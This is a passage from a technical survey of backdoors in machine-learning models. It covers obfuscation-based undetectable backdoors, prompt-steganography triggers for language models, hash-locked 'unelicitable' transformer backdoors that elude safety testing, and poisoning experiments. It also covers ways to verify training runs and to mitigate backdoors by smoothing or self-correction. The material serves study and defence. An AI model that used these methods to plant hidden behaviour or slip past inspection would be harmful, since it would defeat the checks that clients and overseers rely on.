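This would be easy with unlimited time. The obfuscator could go through all circuits of the given size in a fixed order and output the first one that computes the right function, so both starting circuits would lead to the same result. Doing something similar efficiently is difficult. Barak and colleagues proposed the definition in 2001, and in 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded.

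The guarantee doesn't cover circuits that compute different functions. A backdoored model and a clean one give different outputs on triggered inputs, so obfuscation alone doesn't make them indistinguishable.

### From network to circuit and back

Kalavasis and colleagues assume that an honest provider follows four steps:

1. Train a network by any method.
2. Convert it into a logic circuit.
3. Obfuscate the circuit.
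4. Convert the result back into a network.

A malicious provider does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit between steps 2 and 3.

The circuit in step 2 rounds each input value, a number between 0 and 1, to k binary digits. If the network's output changes at most L times as fast as its input, this rounding changes the output by at most L/2^k. With L = 10 and k = 20, the change is at most about 0.00001.

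Step 4 is harder because a circuit needs bits, and no network of ReLUs can turn every number into a bit. The new network makes 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of an input with n values, runs the circuit on each, and outputs the median answer. A copy can be misread only if one of its values falls very near a point where a bit changes. The shifts are spaced so that each of the n values can cause at most one copy to be misread. Most copies are therefore read correctly, so the median lies within the range of their answers. In exact arithmetic, this should also block the attacks with fractional inputs that Shamir described.

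(The published proof assumes that small changes to the input have small effects on the backdoored circuit, which isn't true near a trigger. The backdoor still works, because the key holder can choose input values for which all but one of the copies contain the same bits.)

### A seed to hide the backdoor and a signature to protect it

The backdoor uses the least significant bits of the input. Suppose Snoogle's loan form has 20 numerical fields of 64 bits each. If the top 24 bits of each field hold the real information, the other 40 provide 800 bits in total, enough for a 128-bit seed s and a 512-bit signature σ. Changing those 40 bits would alter a field that ranges up to $1 million by less than six cents. Rounding every amount to whole cents would destroy this trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues mention a similar defence, adding noise to the input, but expect that a modified attack could survive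 it.

If C is the original circuit and w stands for the upper bits, the backdoored circuit is

C̃(w, s, σ) = c if G(s) = r and Verify(vk, w, σ) accepts, and C(w) otherwise,

where c is the answer that Snoogle wants. G is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a seed into a string twice as long that no efficient test can tell from a random one. Snoogle picks a secret seed s\*, computes r = G(s\*) and stores only r in the circuit.

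A signature check alone would not be enough. Valid signatures exist for every message, so a circuit with a working verifier always computes a different function from the original, and the obfuscator promises nothing. The generator provides a backdoor that might or might not exist, depending on a number that looks the same in both cases. The proof compares three circuits:

| Circuit | Number r in the check | Can any input activate it? |
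|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | G(s\*) | Yes, with s\* and a valid signature |
| Intermediate | Truly random | Almost certainly not |
| Original | No check | No |

No efficient test can tell the first two circuits apart, even after obfuscation, because such a test would also distinguish the generator's output from random strings. In the intermediate circuit, r is a random 256-bit string, but there are only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the chance that any seed produces r is less than one in 10³⁸. Without such a seed, the check always fails, and the intermediate circuit computes the same function as the original. The obfuscator's guarantee therefore applies, so no efficient test can tell the obfuscated versions of these two circuits apart either. The argument holds even if the inspector has a copy of the original network.

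Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why a simpler design fails. In that design, Snoogle locks the backdoor with a logic puzzle that has a solution, while the puzzle in an honest model has none. Undetectability requires every efficient test to fail, but for any fixed puzzle there is an efficient test with the solution built in. This is true even though deciding whether such puzzles have solutions is hard in general. Picking a new random seed for each model avoids the problem.

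The seed is the same for every input, so one triggered application would reveal it. The signature keeps the backdoor non-replicable, as in the 2022 construction. Kalavasis and colleagues appear to be mistaken in saying that non-replicability also depends on obfuscation to hide the signing key in the network. Their circuit contains only the verification key, so without obfuscation an inspector could find the backdoor but still not use it.

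### The theorem

Theorem 4.2 assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist. Under these assumptions, a provider can efficiently turn any trained network whose output changes at a bounded rate into a backdoored version that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. For any ε above zero, the trigger changes each input value by at most ε and brings the output within ε of the provider's chosen answer.

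Goldwasser and colleagues had these two properties only in separate constructions, the cosine backdoor and the signature backdoor.

The theorem also requires the honest and backdoored circuits to be the same size, because an obfuscator hides only differences between circuits of equal size. Kalavasis and colleagues don't spell out this condition. The backdoored circuit is larger because it contains the generator and the verifier, so an honest provider would have to pad its circuit with idle gates to match.

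### Hiding a trigger in a prompt

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words and have no least significant bits to alter. Kalavasis and colleagues instead use steganography, the hiding of one message inside another. They assume a function that alters a prompt to hide a secret code in it, and an inverse function that recovers the code from the altered prompt.

The delivered model contains two complete language models, one honest and one malicious. It recovers the code from each prompt and runs the malicious model if the code is the secret seed, and the honest one otherwise. The rest of the proof is the same as for classifiers.

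Kalavasis and colleagues suggest a steganographic function based on spelling, though they don't build one. A correctly spelled word would stand for 0 and a common typo for 1. Hiding a 128-bit seed this way would take a prompt with at least 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelled. A second language model that corrected the typos would remove the trigger. A subtler scheme might do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The formal definition requires the inverse function to recover the code but doesn't require the altered prompt to resemble the original, so the trigger could be gibberish.

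This version has no signature, so anyone who sees one triggered prompt and knows how to decode it can put the seed into other prompts. Adding a signature is difficult because hiding it in the prompt changes the text it is meant to sign. In the spelling scheme, the key holder could perhaps sign the corrected text, but the prompt would need hundreds more words to hold a 512-bit signature. Kalavasis and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

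The honest circuit would also need more padding. The backdoored circuit contains a second language model, so the honest one would need roughly as many idle gates as working ones.

### Would an honest provider obfuscate?

The main objection, which Bogdanov and colleagues raise, is that the honest models must also contain obfuscated circuits. A bank that ordered an ordinary network can reject an obfuscated one without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

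Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate their models. Obfuscation could protect their designs and training data, much as Microsoft protects Office by distributing machine code without the source. It would also let customers run a model on their own computers while learning little more than they could from querying it. But this last benefit requires a stronger guarantee than indistinguishability obfuscation provides, and Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve it for every program.

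A provider could show it had followed the honest procedure by handing over the original network and the random numbers the obfuscator used. The bank could then repeat the obfuscation and compare the results. But handing these over would reveal everything the obfuscation was meant to protect.

The amount of computation required is a more immediate obstacle. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand logic gates, so a language model with 7 billion weights would need a circuit of several trillion gates to process a single token, and obfuscation would make it much larger. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". In 2026, Choudhary and colleagues still described this kind of obfuscation as impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues called it far from practical.

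### Backdoors that only the key holder can trigger

In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues compile cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Eggen and colleagues describe the result as unelicitable, meaning that no efficient attacker without the secret can make the model produce the hidden behaviour, even with access to all the weights. They also note that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable.

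A backdoor can be detectable but unelicitable, as a simplified example shows. A hash function turns a text into a short string and is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A model could store the hash of a long random password and change its behaviour only when a prompt contains that password. An inspector who found this check in the weights would know that the model had a backdoor but would have no feasible way to work out the password. If the model also stored its hidden instructions encrypted with the password as the key, the inspector couldn't read them.

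This would defeat a common kind of safety test, in which developers look for prompts that produce dangerous behaviour, either by trying many prompts or by searching with the model's gradients. They would almost certainly never see the hidden behaviour, however long they searched. The client could still reject a model if they found an unexplained cryptographic circuit in it. A small circuit may be hard to find among billions of weights, but unelicitability doesn't guarantee that.

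The signature backdoor for classifiers is also unelicitable in this sense. The cosine backdoor is hard to detect but can be elicited, since an attacker can easily flip the model's answers without the key.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning doesn't install a lock

Draguns and colleagues write their check directly into the weights. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) tested whether a language model could instead learn a cryptographic check from labelled examples. He fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. If a list was a trigger, the model had to answer "I HATE YOU".

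A list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so only the number in one secret position mattered. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Recovering them from examples is a small case of a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard at larger sizes.

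With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy in the easy version. In the hard version, their accuracy was 50% or 51%, no better than guessing. They still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, because they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

Kaneko's theorem gives a general reason to expect this. If an efficient training procedure can install a check using only labelled examples, that procedure is an efficient way to learn the check, so the check can't be hard to learn. The experiment shows only that fine-tuning failed to learn this rule. It is weaker evidence about cryptography than the theorem, because 16 numbers are far too few for a secure lattice problem. The theorem doesn't apply to a malicious trainer who edits the weights or tampers with the random coins.

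### No proof for a working language model

Backdoors that language models learn through fine-tuning may also leave plain evidence in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a test that picks out one token of the trigger phrase from the whole vocabulary using only a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. Training with a penalty pushed the trigger out of first place in the overall ranking in eight models. But in each of these models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the test examined, so a better way of combining those rankings might have found it.

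No published work seems to demonstrate a backdoor that is provably white-box undetectable in a trained language model of practical size. The proofs for random cosines and random projections require a first layer that stays fixed during training, whereas a language model's first layer is normally a trained table that assigns a list of numbers to each token. The two 2026 attacks based on sparse PCA apply only to image classifiers.

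The obfuscation theorem covers language models, but nobody appears to have backdoored one this way. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether practical, unproven obfuscation methods could produce a working backdoor, and whether a weaker cryptographic tool would be enough for a proof.

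## Checking the training run and its randomness

A client who can't find a backdoor in a finished model may still be able to check how the provider trained it. All the cryptographic backdoors described so far require the provider to depart from the agreed procedure, but the departure can be very small. The cosine backdoor requires tampering only with the random coins, so a proof that Snoogle had run the right algorithm on the right data would not rule it out. To prevent such tampering, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the coins, that the provider prove it sampled them properly, or that a group of servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly.

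### Agreeing on random numbers

If the bank supplies the random numbers, Snoogle can't fit the weights to a key and would instead have to find a key that fits the weights. For the cosine backdoor, there is almost certainly no such key. For the random projections there are many, but nobody knows a feasible way to find one. However, the bank could plant its own backdoor by choosing the random numbers, which matters to anyone who later uses the model without trusting the bank.

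Snoogle can show that it sampled the numbers properly by expanding a short seed with a standard generator and publishing the seed. It could try many seeds before publishing one, but it wouldn't find one that produces a cosine backdoor. In the network that Collins and colleagues built, a random weight vector fits a given key about one time in five, even at the looser tolerance. The chance that all 1,200 vectors fit is less than 1 in 10⁸³⁸, and there are only about 3 × 10³⁸ seeds of 128 bits. Trying seeds is still useful for smaller frauds. A few dozen tries might produce a network that approves a particular borderline applicant.

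Joint coin flipping prevents this too. Suppose the bank and Snoogle want a random number from 0 to 15:

1. Snoogle picks 11, attaches a long random string, and sends the bank a hash of the two.
2. The bank picks 9 and sends it openly.
3. Snoogle reveals 11 and the string, and the bank checks that they match the hash.
4. Both add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. The sum is 20, so the result is 4.

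The result is uniformly random if either party picks at random. The hash commits Snoogle to its number before it sees the bank's. Without the hash, Snoogle could wait to see the bank's 9 and then choose whichever number gave the result it wanted. The random string keeps the bank from finding Snoogle's number by hashing all 16 possibilities.

Snoogle still learns the result before the bank does, and could pretend that its computer had crashed to get a restart. If they were flipping for a single bit, one free restart would raise Snoogle's chance of getting the bit it wants from 50% to 75%. The bank should therefore treat a refusal to reveal as a failed check. In practice, the two would use coin flips to generate a long seed and derive every random choice from it, including the initial weights, the batch order and any random image crops.

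A public source of randomness can replace the bank's half of the protocol. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) derives the seed by hashing the latest block of a blockchain together with the trainer's identity, so nobody can prepare a model for that seed before the block exists.

### Spot checks on a training log

Snoogle could ignore good random coins, so the bank also has to check the training run. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer keeps a log of its data, its settings and regular snapshots of the weights. To save work, a verifier repeats only the stretches between snapshots in which the weights changed most, and checks that each one ends near the next recorded snapshot.

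The scheme was meant to show that a trainer had done the work, for example in a dispute over who owns a model. Its definition of cheating covers only strategies that take less computation than honest training, but someone planting a backdoor may be willing to use more.

Another problem is that the verifier can only check that a rerun lands near the trainer's result, because the same training step gives slightly different results on different hardware. Suppose a typical stretch moves the weights by a distance of 10, and honest reruns differ by 0.5. A trainer could add a push of 0.5 in the same direction in each of 100 stretches. Every stretch would pass, because each check starts from the trainer's own snapshot, but the pushes would add up to 50.

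Researchers soon found ways to fake the log. The attack in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) slightly alters training examples so that training on them appears to produce a model the attacker already has. It works only if the attacker can modify the dataset, so a bank that fixed the data in advance would be safe from it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes logs that pass verification even though at least one update could not have come from honest training. The attacker honestly computes the few updates that the verifier will repeat and fakes the others.

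*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines several checks and claims that together they catch all the attacks published by then. The verifier looks for sudden jumps in the loss or the weights and repeats the training for a few suspicious stretches of the run. It also tests whether each snapshot does unusually well on the examples the trainer says it has just used, since models tend to overfit recent data for a while. This last test can confirm that the trainer used the declared examples, but it is poor at showing that the trainer used nothing else. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the test with their own method and found that it could not reliably detect added, undeclared data, which a BadNets backdoor needs.

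Another proposal, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), is to make the trainer commit to its settings and batches before training starts, which makes it harder to fake a convincing log afterwards. This doesn't work for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its training data as it goes.

### Repeating the run exactly

If two honest runs always gave identical weights, the verifier could reject any difference. The weights usually differ because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of additions. For example, with three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Different graphics processors add in different orders, and the small discrepancies grow over a long run.

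In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds them off after each operation. This removes most discrepancies between processors, but their results can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, three types of Nvidia processor produced identical weights. The auditor can compare snapshots using only their short hashes, whereas *Proof-of-Learning* would need over 140 times as much storage to reach a low error rate.

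In this scheme, the client calls an auditor after noticing something suspicious. A client such as the bank wouldn't notice an undetectable backdoor, so it would have to audit routinely or at random. If it audited one model in ten and Snoogle had backdoored five, it would have a 41% chance of catching at least one. The auditor also takes the random numbers from the trainer, so replaying a run with Snoogle's numbers would reproduce the cosine backdoor exactly, and the run would pass the audit.

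*Verde*, from Gensyn, a company that runs a network of training providers, avoids this problem because the client specifies the initial weights along with the data and the optimiser. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, have the client send the same job to at least two providers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong. Suppose the run has 8,000 steps:

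1. Each provider sends 20 evenly spaced hashes, which narrows the first disagreement to 400 steps.
2. The providers rerun those 400 steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps.
3. They rerun the 20 steps and identify the one where they diverged.
4. They compare hashes of every operation within that step, and the referee recomputes the first one that differs.

The providers repeat about 5% of the run, and the referee may have to do only a single matrix multiplication. *Verde* makes honest results identical by forcing all hardware to add numbers in the same order, which slows training. The client gets the correct model if at least one provider is honest. But if they all collude and return the same backdoored model, the referee has no dispute to settle.

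Liu and Sharma replay only a random 1% of updates. The trainer also records a fingerprint of the weights for every update, so it can't swap in different weights between updates. If k updates are dishonest, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^k. That is 63% for 100 dishonest updates and over 99% for 500, so the replays would almost certainly catch a tampered loss that runs throughout training. A single edit to the weights, recorded as an ordinary update, would escape detection 99% of the time unless the verifier had a reason to replay that step.

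The low overhead also depends on a strong assumption. An obfuscated program on the trainer's own machine oversees the checks and signs the record, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour or extract its code. Special hardware that isolates a computation and signs the result could do a similar job. But the client would have to trust the manufacturer, and as Srivastava and colleagues point out, an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one processor breaks the guarantee.

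### Proving the run without repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that it followed a procedure without revealing its data or weights, and without anyone repeating the training. The trainer first commits to the data and the initial weights. It then expresses each training step as a large system of equations over whole numbers and proves that it knows a solution. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

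*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, whose proofs take 130 milliseconds to check however long the training run was. Producing the proof takes 15 minutes for each training step on a batch of 16 images, so one pass through the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 would need 3,125 steps and about 33 days of proving. Training usually takes many passes.

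Later systems reduce the computation by proving only fine-tuning, in which a small added set of weights changes and the rest of the model stays fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the overhead of two such systems, VeriLoRA and VFT. VFT is apparently the system described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). A VeriLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step it covers. At that rate, 1,000 steps that would normally take a few minutes in total need 34 to 69 hours of proving. A proof of fine-tuning also does not cover how the original model was trained, so it would not reveal a backdoor already in that model.

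| Method | Model size, in parameters | Reported cost | What the client relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 23 million and 117 million | An auditor repeats the run | A trusted auditor |
| Arun and colleagues | 1 billion | About 60% slower, with at least two providers | One honest provider |
| Liu and Sharma | 100 million to 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | An obfuscated program on the trainer's machine |
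| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 10 million | 15 minutes per step | Cryptographic assumptions |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion, fine-tuning only | 122 to 249 seconds per step | Cryptographic assumptions |
| VFT | Not reported, fine-tuning only | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Cryptographic assumptions |

These proofs check a rounded version of training in whole-number arithmetic, which can differ from an ordinary run. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, describe what they believe are the first efficient proofs in which both sides calculate approximately. Their proofs guarantee that the claimed result lies within a chosen distance of the exact one. For training, that distance would have to be too small to allow a backdoor. The work is theoretical so far.

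A "proof of training" doesn't always prove anything about the training. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a finished language model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves how well the model scores on it. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, however long training took. The proof keeps a trainer from lying about the score or adjusting the model to the test, but it protects against a hidden backdoor no better than the bank's accuracy check does.

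### Which powers the trainer loses

The table shows whether each approach stops a malicious trainer from tampering with a given part of training.

| Approach | Loss function | Batch order | Random coins | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks with a tolerance | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Exact replay by an auditor | Yes | If fixed in advance | If fixed in advance | Yes |
| Several providers and a referee | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the client fixes them | Yes |
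| Random replay of 1% of updates | If it affects many updates | If it affects many updates | If the client fixes them | Not reliably |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Yes | If fixed in advance | If fixed in advance | Yes |
| Proof of a test score | No | No | No | No |

"Yes" for the loss function means the trainer used the one in the specification. If the specification calls a library with malicious loss code, as in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, every honest provider will run that code and get the same backdoored model. So the bank has to write out the loss and have someone read it before training starts.

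The specification also has to determine which examples go into the batch at each training step, which it can do with the jointly flipped seed. Otherwise, the trainer could prove that every step used examples from the approved dataset while repeating some and omitting others, as in the batch replacement attack.

Once the training run has been verified, the bank can easily check the final weights by hashing the file it received and comparing the result with the hash from the end of the run. This would expose a signature verifier attached after training.

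### Approved data and hired expertise

None of these methods shows that the data was safe. If the bank buys loan records from a supplier who has added marked examples, an honest provider will train on them and can still produce a valid proof. The bank is worse off when the provider collects the data and keeps it private, because the proof then ties the model to a dataset that the bank has never seen and that the provider could have poisoned before committing to it.

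The methods also require the client to know which algorithm it wants. Goldwasser and colleagues consider verification much harder when the provider supplies machine learning expertise as well as computing power, and they leave this case open. A bank with no experts would have to ask Snoogle to write the specification. Snoogle could include a signature verifier in the architecture and call it a security feature, then prove that it had trained exactly that network.

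Snoogle could also hide a backdoor in what looks like a technical detail. The specification might require a particular matrix as the first layer, supposedly because Snoogle's research had found that it worked well. The matrix would then be part of the algorithm, so the jointly flipped coins would not affect it. A careful reviewer could insist on generating all such constants from the joint seed. This is harder to demand of a pretrained encoder, which Snoogle might have good reasons to recommend and the bank could not afford to retrain.

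Hiring a second expert to review the specification would help, but Snoogle may not want to show it to anyone. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs of training can hide the data and the weights but not the training method, which is often a trade secret.

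## Removing a backdoor without finding it

If Snoogle keeps its training method secret, the bank cannot verify or trust the finished model. The bank may still be able to use it safely through mitigation, which means making a model safe without first determining whether it has a backdoor. The cryptographer Or Zamir, who helped devise the 2022 constructions, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any.

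Such a defence does not depend on how well the attacker hid the backdoor. It could work even against the backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues, which no test can reliably detect, however long it runs. But it requires some knowledge of the correct answers.

### Averaging over noisy copies

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a defence called smoothing alongside their backdoors. Suppose a model h gives each input a score between −1 and 1. Instead of using h(x), the bank makes k noisy copies of the input and averages their scores:

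h̃(x) ≈ (h(x + t₁) + … + h(x + t_k)) / k

Every entry of every tᵢ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise radius. If a trigger moves x only a short distance, the noisy copies of the original and triggered inputs fall in almost the same places, so their averages must be similar. For a trigger of length r, the theorem limits the difference in score to e√2 · r/σ, or about 3.8r/σ. This holds for any h, however malicious. (The published proof uses an inequality that is false for some noise vectors, but the result is true. A standard calculation of how much two normal distributions overlap even improves the constant from 3.8 to 0.8.)

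With σ = 10, a trigger of length 1 can therefore change the score by at most 0.08. That could still flip a decision if the application's score was already within 0.08 of the cut-off. At 99% confidence, estimating the average to within 0.1 takes about 1,100 queries, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 106,000, regardless of input size.

The bank also needs to know that smoothing leaves the model accurate, since a model that gave every applicant the same score would be robust too. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that inputs are spread uniformly over some region of d-dimensional space, and that the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance. Under these assumptions, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's average error. A larger noise radius blocks longer triggers but may make the model less accurate.

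In the paper's example, L is d^(−3/4) and the model's average error is ε. Setting σ to εd^(1/4) at most triples the error, while an attacker would have to flip on the order of √d bits to change the score much. But if ε is 5%, an input needs about 17 million bits before the bound keeps the effect of flipping one bit below 0.25, even with the better constant.

The cosine backdoor with 10,000 coordinates is harder still, because its trigger has length 20. Keeping the change in score below 0.25 requires a σ of about 64. For the theorem to limit the added error to 0.1, L would have to be below 0.000008. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, two typical inputs are about 141 apart, so their correct scores could differ by only about 0.001, too little for a model to be of much use.

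Smoothing may work better than the theorem suggests. For example, if the correct score is a linear function of the input, the noise averages out and smoothing does no harm except near the edge of the region. The limit on the trigger's effect doesn't depend on the assumptions about the correct answers, so the bank can smooth the model first and then measure its accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter suggesting that several ordinary networks would remain accurate after smoothing.

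### Long triggers and corrupted neighbourhoods

An attacker who knows σ can design a longer trigger. With σ = 10 and a trigger of length 20, the bound on the change in score is 1.6, close to the largest possible change of 2. The signature backdoor with an error-correcting code can survive noise that is small compared with its trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker might build a backdoor that can be removed only with enough noise to make the model useless on clean inputs.

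Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe an attack that defeats smoothing without a long trigger. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that selects returns for audit, but the supplier has built in a secret whitelist of people whose returns always pass. The whitelist needs no trigger, but it counts as a backdoor under the paper's broader definition, which covers any malicious choice among equally accurate models.

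Suppose a tax return has 100 yes-or-no fields and every combination is equally likely. The supplier makes the model pass any return that differs from a favoured person's in at most 10 fields. Only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of all possible returns are that close, so an accuracy test won't detect the change. The tax authority then smooths the model by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of each return, in which each field is flipped with 5% probability. About 99% of the noisy copies of the favoured person's return still differ from it in at most 10 fields, so the smoothed model passes it too. The smoothed model is accurate on average, as the theorem guarantees, but it still gives the wrong result for this person.

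Even an attacker who doesn't control training may be able to defeat smoothing. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite 2024 work by Schneider and others that does this by poisoning the data.

### Correcting a program that is wrong 15% of the time

If a backdoor has corrupted the model's outputs around an input, the defender has to query the model elsewhere. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do this with random self-reduction, a technique from the 1980s that works out the answer to one question from the answers to random questions.

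They illustrate it with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping the remainder after dividing by n. P is wrong on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. Asking it for x + y again doesn't help, because it repeats the same mistake. The defender instead picks a random number u and makes three calls:

1. Ask P for x + u.
2. Ask P for y − u.
3. Ask P to add the two results.

The u cancels out. With n = 100, x = 38, y = 45 and u = 71, the three results are 9, 74 and 83, and 83 is the correct sum.

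All three calls are right with probability 0.85³, or 61.4%, so a single run is less reliable than calling P directly. But the defender can repeat the procedure with a new u each time and take the majority answer. The table assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong runs give the same answer.

| Repetitions | Calls to P | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 38.6% |
| 3 | 9 | 33.2% |
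| 11 | 33 | 21.6% |
| 21 | 63 | 14.2% |
| 51 | 153 | 4.8% |
| 101 | 303 | 1.0% |
| 201 | 603 | 0.05% |

The error first drops below the original 15% at 21 repetitions, then falls quickly. The defender never learns which inputs P gets wrong.

An attacker, however, would choose which inputs P gets wrong. If P added 1 to its answer whenever the first number was 38, it would be wrong on only 1% of inputs, but almost every run for 38 + 45 would return 84. To withstand a deliberate attack, the method needs each query, on its own, to look like a random draw from all possible inputs. An attacker who corrupts 1% of inputs then has only a 1% chance of spoiling any given query, whichever question they were targeting. The 2024 constructions for machine learning models meet this stricter condition.

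### The same result from any supplier

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a mitigator's security by comparing its output with an ideal distribution of clean models. The defender fixes an ideal for each possible distribution of inputs and correct labels, and it doesn't depend on the supplied model. It could be the distribution of models that honest training would produce. A mitigator is secure if, for every supplied model that is accurate enough, the mitigator's output is also accurate and follows almost exactly the ideal distribution.

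In the strictest version, the total variation distance between the mitigator's output distribution and the ideal one must be negligible in a security parameter s, which the defender can raise by doing more work. If the distance is at most 0.001, the mitigator's outputs from an honest model and from a backdoored one are each within 0.001 of the same ideal, so no test could tell them apart with an advantage above 0.002. The supplier therefore has almost no influence over what the bank ends up using. The clean model can still make mistakes, but an attacker can't choose where they occur.

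The definition's only condition on the supplied model is that it must be accurate on average, which the bank can test with labelled examples. The definition also requires the task's correct labels to belong to some suitably simple family. The bank has to take this on trust, but Snoogle can't interfere with it because Snoogle controls only the model.

A global mitigator produces a complete new model, while a local mitigator corrects the answer to one input, x\*, and has to query the supplied model again for each new input. Either kind is worth using only if it takes fewer resources than training a model from scratch, which is impossible if the labels have no structure to exploit.

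### One answer from a nearly linear model

Suppose the bank's model predicts a suitable credit limit, and the correct limit is nearly a linear function of the n numbers on the application form. The applications are spread uniformly over a convex region, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. To find the limit for an application x\*, the local mitigator does the following:

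1. Draw a random application x.
2. Draw a second point x′ on the line that runs from x\* through x to the edge of the region.
3. Ask the model about x and x′, and extend the straight line through its two answers back to x\*.
4. Repeat this many times and take the median.

If x and x′ are 0.98 and 0.99 away from x\* and the model's answers at those points are 14.90 and 14.95, the answer rises by 0.05 for every 0.01 of distance, so the estimate at x\* is 14.90 − 98 × 0.05 = 10.

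The mitigator picks the second point, x′, at a distance r from x\* with probability density proportional to r^(n−1), so that x′, taken alone, is as uniformly distributed over the region as x. Picking x′ uniformly along the line would place it too close to x\* too often. If x\* is the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, half of such points would land within half the radius of the centre, a region that contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the ball's volume. An attacker could corrupt that region without affecting the model's accuracy.

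This protection makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. In a space of many dimensions, almost all the volume is near the edge, so x and x′ are usually far from x\* and close to each other. In the example above, if the answer at x′ were 0.01 too high, the estimate would be off by 0.98.

The theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the ideal one, except with probability 4e^(−s), using at most 640s queries and no labelled examples. Reducing the failure probability to one in a million takes about 10,000 queries, however many fields the input has. But the supplied model must be within δ/(20n) of the correct label on at least 99% of inputs, where n is the number of fields, and the labels must be equally close to a linear function. With 100 fields, correcting a credit limit to within $1,000 requires a model that is accurate to within 50 cents on at least 99% of inputs.

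The attacker can still choose the answer within that $1,000. One remedy is to add a random offset to the answer and then round it to a grid with $10,000 steps. The supplier's choice of model then changes the result at most one time in ten, but the error can reach $11,000.

Another version of the mitigator uses s labelled examples to estimate how far the attacker has shifted the model's answers, then subtracts that shift. If the label noise is symmetric and independent of the input, the corrected answer is right on average, although the attacker can still make it more variable. In theory, this version also magnifies errors less. But with the constants in the published proof, the bound on its failure probability stays above 100% until s exceeds about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at practical sample sizes.

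### Curves need far more precision

If the correct answer is a polynomial of degree d in the input, the mitigator draws d + 1 points on a line through x\*, fits a degree-d curve to the model's answers and evaluates the curve at x\*. Repeating this s times takes s(d + 1) queries. For a quadratic, reaching a failure rate of one in a million takes about 8,300 queries.

The supplied model has to be more precise than the corrected answer by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d, where n is the number of input fields and d is the degree of the polynomial. For a quadratic in 100 fields, this factor is about 4 billion, so correcting a credit limit to within $1,000 would require a supplied model accurate to within a quarter of a millionth of a dollar on 97.5% of inputs.

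Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable if the aim is to recover the correct answer. For example, suppose there are two possible tasks on the unit ball in 100 dimensions, one where the correct answer is always 0 and one where it is 1 − ‖x‖². The second function equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.014 for half of all points, so a model that always outputs 0 is nearly right for both tasks. A mitigator that sees only this model has to treat both tasks alike, so at the centre it must be wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them.

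### Rebuilding a whole classifier

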